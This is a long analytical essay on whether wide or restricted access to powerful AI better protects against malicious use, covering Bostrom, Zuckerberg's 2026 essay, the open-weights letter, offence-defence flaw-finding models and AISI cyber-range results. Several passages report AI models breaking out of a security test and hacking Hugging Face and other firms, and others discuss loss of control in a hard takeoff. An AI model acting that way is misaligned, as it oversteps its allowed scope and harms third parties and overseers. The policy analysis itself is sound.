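Alfred Nobel invented dynamite for mining and construction. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a scholars' discussion of a book, recounts how he tried to control it through patents and his own factories, but competitors still brought out as many as 125 varieties. Governments were slow to regulate a product that railways and mines wanted. Cronin, in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, attributes the birth of modern terrorism in Europe to dynamite and the mass-market newspaper. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, she found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. We would expect this pattern if access drives attacks, but factories also tended to be near industrial cities, which had many angry people and many targets.

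The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov rifle in 1948, and the state kept it secret, even from its allies, until the mid-1950s. Nikita Khrushchev then spread it as a diplomatic gift and a form of currency, and within a few years factories in China, Egypt and Poland were making it. Law and colleagues cite Cronin's figures, which show that rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin cautions that the rifle is only one reason for the increase. Another obvious reason is the end of the European empires, which changed what many governments were willing to fight for.

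These cases support the claim that some people will use a destructive tool once they can get it, but they are weaker evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis, because civilisation survived both weapons. A bomb or a rifle kills few people at a time, and by Bostrom's standard even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were insignificant. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, adds that nearly all the traits on Cronin's list also make a technology useful for good purposes, so a government can't use the list to decide which technologies to restrict.

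### Objections to the model

People who want to cause mass death rarely have the skill to do it. Multiplying N by m assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want mass death, but years of training and a career probably select against it. Aum is some evidence for this, since a rich cult with thousands of members found nobody who could do the work. AI could weaken this protection. If a model supplies the skill, the people with the capability come to resemble the general population, and m rises along with N. How much m rises depends on whether AI can also make up for poor laboratory technique, impatience and bad judgement, all of which were common in Aum.

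Attempts are not independent either. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some method of attack works for everyone who tries it, and a 90 per cent chance that it works for nobody. On average a tenth of attempts still succeed, but the chance of at least one success in 20 years drops from 86 per cent to about 10. If the method does work, however, there are around twenty successes. War on the Rocks describes how successful anarchist bombings encouraged others to turn to anarchism, which led to more bombings and better tactics. A first success may therefore raise m. It may also alert the authorities, who arrested Asahara after the subway attack, and so lower q, but neither effect would matter much if the first success killed billions.

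The most common objection is that mass attacks of this kind have been rare. Mark Zuckerberg raises it about biology and chemistry in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, yet this has rarely become a significant issue, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He also acknowledges that there are few precedents to judge from.

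Mass killing may be rare because it is difficult or because few people want to do it. Better AI changes little if few people want to, but if many have wanted to and found it too hard, AI removes the difficulty that was protecting everyone. There is evidence for both explanations. Aum had the desire, and no financial motive, but its biological programme failed because the work was too difficult. However, Cronin notes that most terrorists still use familiar weapons, including vehicles and knives, which suggests that many of them aren't looking for the deadliest method available.

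A long period without a successful attack is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If successful attacks occurred at an average rate of 0.03 a year, there would be a 41 per cent chance of seeing none in thirty years, but a 45 per cent chance of at least one in the next twenty. The record also comes from years when N had its old value, so it doesn't directly measure the risk at a new value.

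Zuckerberg proposes changing strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That is sensible where early attacks are likely to be small, as most of Aum's were. It fails if the first successful attack is catastrophic, or if a second attacker can copy the first before defences are built.

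## The argument that wide availability protects society

Advocates of wide availability expect that if everyone had powerful AI, the few people who want to cause mass harm would lose to everyone else.

### The Dr. Evil question

OpenAI's founders took this view when they launched it in December 2015. They planned to fund research for non-commercial use (Fortune, 2015), and OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that everyone could use the results. Levy asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Altman answered that most humans are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought it would be much worse if Dr. Evil got hold of a single overwhelmingly powerful AI, because nothing could counteract it.

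The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He thought both sides of the conversation had skipped the harder problem of whether anyone could control such an AI. He replaced Dr. Evil with two other builders. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't bother, so he wins any fair race. If Dr. Good publishes his methods while still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on, so open publication lets the most careless person in the world determine how soon the AI is used.

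Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, because there would then be many AIs of about equal ability and it would matter who owned them. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in roughly a month. Giving everyone an AI would achieve little in that case, because people would lose control of all AIs almost as soon as the first useful one appeared.

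Most of Alexander's argument concerns accidents. On malice, he wrote that if an AI could quickly become more powerful than the US military and still obey its owner, Dr. Evil would be a real danger and nobody should give him the research. He worried much less about one company using such an AI to take over the world. He would have preferred constitutional government, but he thought losing it would be minor compared with human extinction.

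Since then, AI development has been closer to what Altman's answer requires. Several companies have built leading models at about the same time, and open-weight models have followed within months. This pattern may not last once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

OpenAI nevertheless moved towards secrecy. In an early email quoted by Willison (2024), its co-founder Ilya Sutskever conceded that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He proposed becoming less open as AI came closer, but thought openness was useful for recruitment until then.

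Hibbard (2016) still defended openness. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, he answered Alexander by arguing that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, and he hoped to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale projects. If only large organisations have the hardware, publishing a method gives a lone Dr. Amoral little help at first, though this protection weakens as training gets cheaper. Bostrom was more cautious in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good and the long-term effects complicated, and thought that how to weigh them might depend on whether one wants to benefit people alive today or counts future generations equally.

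### The argument in 2026

Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest recent case in the essay that Meta published on 10 August 2026. He thinks that safety comes from a balance of power, in which so many people hold AI that nobody can dominate the rest. His argument rests on five premises, some of which he states more openly than others:

1. Most people would use superintelligence for harmless ends.
2. The people who keep bad actors in check will have more compute, and sometimes better models too.
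3. When many people can examine a system, they find and fix its weaknesses sooner.
4. People, companies and AIs with competing interests hold one another back.
5. AI in a few hands is more dangerous than AI in many.

If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he would have an unfair advantage in court even when he was in the wrong. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg thinks, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better lawyers. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligence for computer security, he could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair and update every system.

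Zuckerberg wants defenders to have some advantages over attackers. He proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can strengthen critical systems early. He would also limit the production and distribution of harmful materials. Most people would use his "personal superintelligence" through an account, so Meta could in principle watch for attackers, and he wants companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. But he also promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a person does, and anyone who misused the system in that mode would be hard to identify.

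Two weeks earlier, on 24 July, a group of companies had defended published weights in particular, as American officials considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which the companies signed, argues that open models lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

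The letter started with about 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August. Signing it did not commit a company to publishing its best model. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, according to Fortune (2026).

### When a well-meaning majority is enough

As noted in the previous section, almost everyone is probably harmless, but whether that protects anybody depends on what the hostile minority needs to succeed.

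In a court case, a better lawyer for one side directly weakens the other, a judge decides between them, and the loser can appeal. Giving both sides equally good lawyers would therefore achieve much of what Zuckerberg hopes for, although he also plans to sell extra compute, so a landlord might still get a better lawyer than his tenant. Someone who wants to conquer a country or dominate a market also has to overpower everyone else, whereas someone who wants to start a pandemic only has to succeed once.

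An invented example shows the difference between competing for influence and attempting a catastrophic attack. Suppose 100 groups have equally good AI and one of them is hostile. If they compete for influence, the hostile group should end up with about 1 per cent of it. Now suppose the hostile group attempts one catastrophic attack a year, with a 5 per cent chance of success each time. The chance of at least one success in 20 years is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

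| Groups with AI | Hostile groups | Hostile share of influence | Success rate per attempt | Chance of catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 63% |

Adding 900 harmless groups cuts the hostile group's influence to a tenth, but it doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe unless the newcomers help to stop attacks. Without that help, catastrophe becomes almost certain if one newcomer in a hundred is hostile. Altman and Zuckerberg are in effect betting that the newcomers would cut each attempt's chance of success at least tenfold, enough to offset the increase in hostile groups.

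In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) gave a more exact account of when a majority can keep its influence. He considered AIs whose goals conflict with people's. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence useful for many different goals. The name comes from game theory, where in some symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy because the first player could steal it.

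Suppose hostile AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. People could split into 99 equal groups, each of which does as well as the AI, and together they would keep about 99 per cent of the influence. The same reasoning applies to a malicious group with an obedient AI, if the group wants influence. Christiano meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and it can fail in several ways.

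One problem is that people may be unable to copy what the minority does. The cryptographer Wei Dai argued in a comment on the post that people might not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI which respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one which doesn't. Christiano himself worried that people would hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Secrecy is another problem, because if a group hides its plans until it strikes, the majority will learn what to copy too late.

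For mass killing, the assumption fails even if everyone is clever and well informed. If a cult releases a disease, the analogous strategy for everyone else is to release a disease of their own, which protects nobody. They need a defence against the cult's disease, and having the same AI as the cult does not guarantee one.

Wei Dai's conclusion favours central control. He wrote that if the assumption is false and people cannot make it true, it would make more sense to gain a big enough advantage to stop hostile AIs from arising, or to get the world's governments to coordinate on stopping them.

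### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Police forces, armies and large companies will own far more compute than a terrorist group. In computer security, they can use it for protection fairly directly by running many copies of a model to look for flaws. But compute protects people only if somebody uses it for that, and Zuckerberg wants most of it to serve individuals' own goals, such as an agent that plans baking recipes for him and his daughter. Defenders also have to cover every target, while an attacker can pick one. Whether a large advantage in compute is enough therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources a defender needs to offset those an attacker uses.

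Zuckerberg's hope that defenders will sometimes have better models is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Giving defenders a head start may well be a good idea, but it restricts access, because the public must get the best models later or not at all. He accepts that the government might need some period of advantage, yet he also warns that slowing American releases by even a month could endanger American leadership.

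A case from July 2026 supports the claim that defenders benefit from open models. OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and hacked the model-hosting website Hugging Face. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a reprint of a CNBC report, gives the account of Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning. He says the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model, but the model's safeguards could not identify the company's work as defensive. Hugging Face then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly".

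GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but still good enough. The attack came from inside a company that mostly sells closed models, so keeping weights secret had not kept outsiders safe. However, Anthropic could have solved Hugging Face's problem by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, without publishing it. The case also doesn't show how much attackers gain from the same open model.

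The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the letter's signatories suggest. When programmers find a flaw in open software, its users generally want the repair. But if the flaw is a model's willingness to help with a weapon, a malicious user wants that help and will keep the unrepaired version. Researchers also can't read a model's weights line by line as they would read code, though they can run experiments on a downloaded model that a developer might not allow on a closed one.

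Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of the letter but disputes its claims about safety. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave pandemic viruses as an example.

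Amodei would settle such questions by requiring developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If a government could forbid its release, his proposal would in practice ban dangerous open-weight models, though not open-weight models in general. As he admits, the tests would have to be global, since developers could otherwise publish from a country that does not require them.

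Tests before release also cannot fully show whether wide access favours defenders. That depends on how much a model improves an attacker's skill and on how quickly thousands of hospitals and companies will use it to protect themselves, and researchers can measure the first more easily than they can predict the second.

### Whether rival AIs would check each other

Zuckerberg admits that the balance of power could break down once AI systems can improve themselves. Such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. The fraction could be very small. If the system has a share s of the world's compute and uses it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it outweighs them when

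100 × s > 1 − s

which is true for any share above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

He proposes that companies wanting to empower individuals should build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while still giving people the "significant majority" of it. A majority alone would not be enough, because by the same arithmetic a self-improving system with 10 per cent of the compute would outweigh the other 90 per cent by about 11 to 1. The proposal works only if everyone else's AI gets the same efficiency gains before the leader can exploit its advantage. Zuckerberg writes that competitors absorb innovations within months, and open publication would shorten that. But months would be too long in the hard takeoff that Alexander described.

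Even without a takeoff, Zuckerberg's plan could balance power among the users of a system without balancing power over the system itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has argued for distributed AI for decades, makes this objection, according to Shimabukuro (2026). If everyone's agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licences, Meta still has power over all of them. Downloadable weights answer this objection much better than accounts do, but they also remove Meta's power to cut off an attacker.

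The risk that whoever controlled concentrated AI might become a tyrant is a serious argument against concentration, but it does not by itself show that everyone should have the most capable models. Zuckerberg mostly compares wide distribution with a single superintelligence controlled by a small group, whereas most proposals for restriction would leave several companies competing under public rules.

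For rivals to check each other, they must also be able to control their own AIs. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that models from several companies, including Meta, had hacked other firms before Anthony Aguirre responded to the essay. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something so much more capable than people. If nobody can control these systems reliably, distributing them widely increases the number of places where one could go wrong.

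Zuckerberg answers that people will not adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise their agents, alignment must have been solved. This doesn't seem to follow, because people adopt products that appear to work, and an agent could behave well in everyday use but badly in a rare situation that hardly any user has encountered. If most agents are copies of a few models, they could all have the same fault. Zuckerberg wants several companies to build models with different values, which would reduce this danger but would not make any one model safer.

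### Who profits from which answer

Nearly every company in the dispute stands to make money if its side wins. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips and has its own open models. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir, a software contractor, have publicly favoured open models that customers can run in their own data centres, according to The News. Many start-ups just want models that are cheaper than the leading closed ones.

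Google and OpenAI joined later, although both mostly sell closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. Anthropic was then the only major frontier company that had not signed, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Anthropic has a financial interest too. Besides testing, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* observes that both measures would protect Anthropic's investment in training. The testing is harder to explain as self-interest because it would also apply to Anthropic's own models, though a rich company can afford tests more easily than a small one.

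The journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about Zuckerberg in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Legal protection for distillation, for example, would let Meta train its models on the work of companies that are ahead of it. Meta also keeps some of its own models closed. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* reports that Meta announced two closed frontier models on 12 October 2026, three days before it published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open.

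Some people take positions that are unexpected given their employer's business. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who called on the US government in July to develop a framework for slowing AI development. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that shared access to open-source AI helps protect voting systems and other public infrastructure from hackers. But its policy counsel, Matt Lane, told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if it were all open source.

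## When better AI helps the attacker and when it helps the defender

As AI improves, it can shift from helping attackers more to helping defenders more, or the reverse, even when both sides have the same AI and spend the same amount on it.

### What the balance measures

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, which favours defence.

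It doesn't follow that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* A wall along half a border does little because attackers can go round the end, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. France never extended its Maginot Line of fortifications to cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done considerably better.

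Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore ask how an attacker's prospects change when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. In their models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws, the extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. This is relevant to AI because AI lets both sides do far more of what they already do for the same money.

Each offense-defense balance belongs to a particular conflict, with its own attacker, defender and objective, as *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on defensive technology, argues. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things that people measure under that name, including cost, damage and the temptation to strike first, and questions whether it is useful to ask which side is ahead overall. For malicious use, the relevant measure is how hard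 it is for a small group to cause even one catastrophe.

### A model of flaw-finding

Suppose a computer system has V flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one first with probability d. A flaw is usable if the attacker has found it and the defender hasn't fixed it in time, which happens with probability a(1 − d). If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is usable is

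1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^V

Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model gives the expected number of usable flaws, which in this notation is V × a × (1 − d).

If both sides have equally good AI, so that a = d, the risk rises and then falls as the AI improves. With V at 100, the chance that the attacker has a usable flaw is about 10 per cent at a = 0.001, when neither side finds much. It is nearly 100 per cent at 0.5, 63 per cent at 0.99, and about 10 per cent again at 0.999.

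The risk rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. If each finds 10 of 100 flaws at random, the defender will have fixed only about one of the attacker's 10. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued for this reason that looking for flaws does little to hamper attackers, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low levels of effort. But if each side finds 99, the defender has missed only one, so the attacker has at most one flaw to use.

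The hump is very wide, with the chance of a usable flaw staying above 99 per cent from a = 0.05 to a = 0.95. The chance falls below half only when the defender fixes more than 99 flaws in 100. The hump is even wider for bigger systems, and with 10,000 flaws the chance doesn't fall back to 10 per cent until a = 0.99999.

The fall also requires the defender to find flaws before the attacker does. Suppose both sides have AI that finds every flaw, they start searching on the same day, and each finds half the flaws first. Then a is 1 but d is only 0.5, and the attacker almost certainly ends up with a flaw it can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model avoids this by assuming that a flaw is harmless if both sides find it. That seems reasonable when a company searches its program before releasing it, but less so for the enormous amount of software already in use.

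However, the formula assumes that the attacker's and defender's searches are independent, and similar AI tools may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap favours the defender. This supports wide access, since a defender who has the attacker's model can look for the flaws that the attacker is likely to find.

Nobody knows where real software lies on the curve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

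### Slow fixes and systems out of reach

AI may speed up finding flaws much more than fixing them. The table shows two variations on the model, again with 100 flaws and equally good searchers. In one, a tenth of the defender's fixes arrive too late. In the other, the defender cannot fix one of the flaws, for example because it is in an old hospital scanner whose maker no longer issues updates.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixes arrive in time | A tenth of fixes arrive too late | One flaw is out of reach |
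|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 63% | nearly 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.999 | 10% | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

In both variations the risk rises and stays high. Better searching can't make up for late fixes, because even a defender who finds every flaw leaves a tenth of them open. With perfect searching on both sides, the risk would fall back to 10 per cent only if no more than one fix in 1,000 were late.

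Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that a defender eventually closes every opening in a finite system if each opening always has some chance of being found, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If the system keeps growing, the defender may eventually deal with each attack without the whole system ever being safe.

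Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats repairs as a queue. A company that finds 20 real flaws a month and can repair 50 can cope with AI that multiplies its discoveries by up to 2.5. If AI multiplies them by four, the company finds 80 flaws a month and its backlog grows by 30 each month. Discoveries may fall once the company has worked through its old flaws, but only if new ones appear more slowly than it can repair them. Faghani adds that overloaded staff get worse at identifying urgent cases. A known flaw is more dangerous than an unknown one only if attackers can learn of it too, which is likely if they have similar AI.

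He also simulated a network of 260 connected computer systems in which AI found flaws eight times as fast. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the links between systems by 60 per cent gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. He claims in the abstract that separating systems can work better than faster repair on networks with a few busy hubs, but this simulation used such a network and adding repair capacity worked better. The inputs are assumptions rather than measurements from companies, so the ranking could easily differ in practice.

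In other models too, relative speed matters more than absolute speed. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the typical number of open flaws stays the same if both sides speed up fourfold, but rises sharply if only the attackers do. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that the expected number of break-ins stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Defenders can also slow attackers down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) mentions locking accounts, limiting how fast data can leave a network and requiring a person to approve risky actions.

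None of this helps a company that invests nothing in defence, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out.

### Five properties that decide the balance

The same reasoning applies outside computing, though Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work. In any field, the balance depends mainly on these questions:

1. Are the weaknesses finite, and can anyone fix them? Missile defence probably fails this test. If each interceptor stops a missile 90 per cent of the time, ten missiles against ten interceptors let one through on average, and 100 against 100 let ten through. More spending on both sides only helps the attacker, unless the defender can fill the sky so completely that nothing gets past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible with missiles but think it might be with swarms of drones.
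2. How fast does a fix spread? A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, whereas a new lock needs somebody to visit the door.
3. How much does an attack cost compared with the defence against it? A roadside bomb is cheap, and protecting every vehicle on every road is not. Pilz and colleagues think this matters most when AI in a field approaches a performance ceiling, because defenders can then no longer count on having a better model.
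4. Can the attacker choose the weakest target? If each of 1,000 hospitals has a 99 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, someone who wants to break into one particular hospital will probably fail. Someone who will settle for any of them, and can try them all, will almost certainly succeed.
5. Does society recover from one success? If it does, the number of successes matters more than whether there is one. In the flaw model, the expected number of usable flaws peaks at 25 and has fallen to nine by a = 0.9, which is a real improvement for a company with good backups. For a catastrophe that nobody can undo, there is hardly any improvement at that point, because the chance of at least one usable flaw is still over 99.9 per cent.

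A defence can also change which attack is most attractive. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* imagines a country that builds an impenetrable wall against one neighbour. Another neighbour had not used a biological weapon because it feared the disease would spread back to its own territory, and the wall removes that fear.

### When publishing knowledge helps attackers more

Publishing a discovery can help attackers use it and help defenders prepare for it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines which effect is larger.

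How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Published weights, for example, are especially useful to people who could run a model but couldn't pay to train it. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists and how much it costs to spread.

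Software flaws meet most of these criteria. Attackers often find them independently, and programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is worse still, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour build better shelters.

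Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing AI research is often less like disclosing software flaws than AI researchers assume. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Programs that detect AI output help somewhat, but attackers can use them too. When a detector removed the fake news articles it caught from the output of a model called Grover, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

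They also reject the common argument that publishing is acceptable because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Since every researcher can make that argument, they propose asking what rule the whole field should follow. This works only if the whole field can be brought to follow the rule.

Their conclusion covers only security and leaves out benefits such as economic growth and better science. It also predates AI that is good at finding and repairing software flaws, an area where their framework is more favourable to publication because the flaws can be fixed. Capable AI also changes the Goldilocks zone. If a model can explain a paper and write the missing code, less skilled people can apply it, and if a model can make the discovery itself, keeping the paper secret achieves little. Access to the model then matters more than access to any one paper.

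### Has the balance rarely shifted?

Some people doubt that AI will shift the balance between attack and defence much in either direction. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the world. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no visible rise in biological attacks. War deaths per person show almost no trend from 1400 to 2013. His tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend themselves. Hackers need secure computers and invaders have to hold what they conquer, so a technology that favours attack or defence doesn't necessarily favour one side.

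War deaths are a poor measure of the balance, though. Commenters on Tabarrok's essay pointed to castles, which favoured defenders until cannon could knock them down. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, adds that a temporary advantage can have lasting effects, since a state that conquers its neighbour may never give the land back. He also notes that wars killing more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. A commenter replied that later wars involved more of the world at once, which explains at least part of that trend.

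The flaw model, too, predicts a long period of stability at the top of the hump, where risk barely changes while both sides improve enormously. Such stability is therefore little evidence of what happens when one side reaches a threshold.

Tabarrok's generalisation holds for malicious use of AI only if attackers need protection from their own weapons, defenders adopt AI about as quickly as attackers do, and there is no threshold ahead. The first condition fails for the people who matter most here because, as Wei Dai observed in reply to Tabarrok, someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease isn't also defending anything. The second is doubtful wherever people have to approve, install or manufacture the defence.

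### The argument from a single undefendable weapon

Some advocates of central control make the opposite generalisation, arguing that one cheap, devastating weapon with no defence would defeat any policy of wide access. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be such a weapon. Even if defenders secured all the world's software and cured every known disease, somebody would eventually make the weapon if AI could show people how. More AI for defenders wouldn't help, so the only remedy would be to stop the AI from spreading.

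The argument needs more than the existence of a terrible weapon:

1. The weapon must be physically possible, and a few uses must be enough to ruin civilisation.
2. AI must supply what its would-be makers lack. For real nuclear bombs, that would mean plutonium or enriched uranium, not just advice.
3. Nobody can develop an affordable defence in time, or keep the ingredients out of private hands.
4. Somebody who would use the weapon must get access to the AI.
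5. There must be no way to give people most of the AI's abilities without this one.

Nobody can tell today whether the first condition holds. The suggested examples of weapons with no defence, such as mirror-image bacteria, are still hypothetical, but we can't show that every possible weapon has a defence, and a superintelligence would be much better than people at finding one that doesn't. Someone who favours releasing a superintelligence's weights is therefore betting that at least one of the other conditions fails.

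The fifth condition is much more plausible for published weights than for a company's service, because the company can block requests for help with a particular weapon, though it would have to do so very reliably. The argument is therefore strong against letting everyone download or train a superintelligence, and weaker against letting everyone have an account. If a defence is possible but would take ten years to build, the argument supports a ten-year delay rather than permanent control.

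The argument for restriction also depends on restriction working. If even one builder escapes the controls and there is no defence against the weapon, central control ends in the same disaster as wide access. It could still be better if it delays that disaster or makes it less likely.

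## What the record shows in computer security

Attackers and defenders both already use AI in computer security, so there is some evidence on which side it has helped more. In 2026, models became much better at attacking networks and finding software flaws. Defenders have used them to find far more flaws than before but have repaired only a small share of those flaws.

### How well models attack a test network

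AISI's 32-step network attack runs on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network built for practising attacks) that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to one part of the network and has to take over the rest. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on this test.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed AISI's second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

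With only ten attempts, 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so some of the difference between the two versions may be luck. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

That calculation assumes he can keep trying. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, whereas in a real company a failed first attempt may alert somebody who shuts the attacker out. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. AISI does not know whether the model could attack well-defended networks, and plans to add defenders to later tests.

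Models also get further through an attack when they can use more computation. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with little money may therefore get less out of a downloaded model than a rich organisation would.

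AISI uses shorter tasks to measure the speed of progress, asking how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of these tasks doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which means the length grows nearly sixfold each year instead of threefold. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

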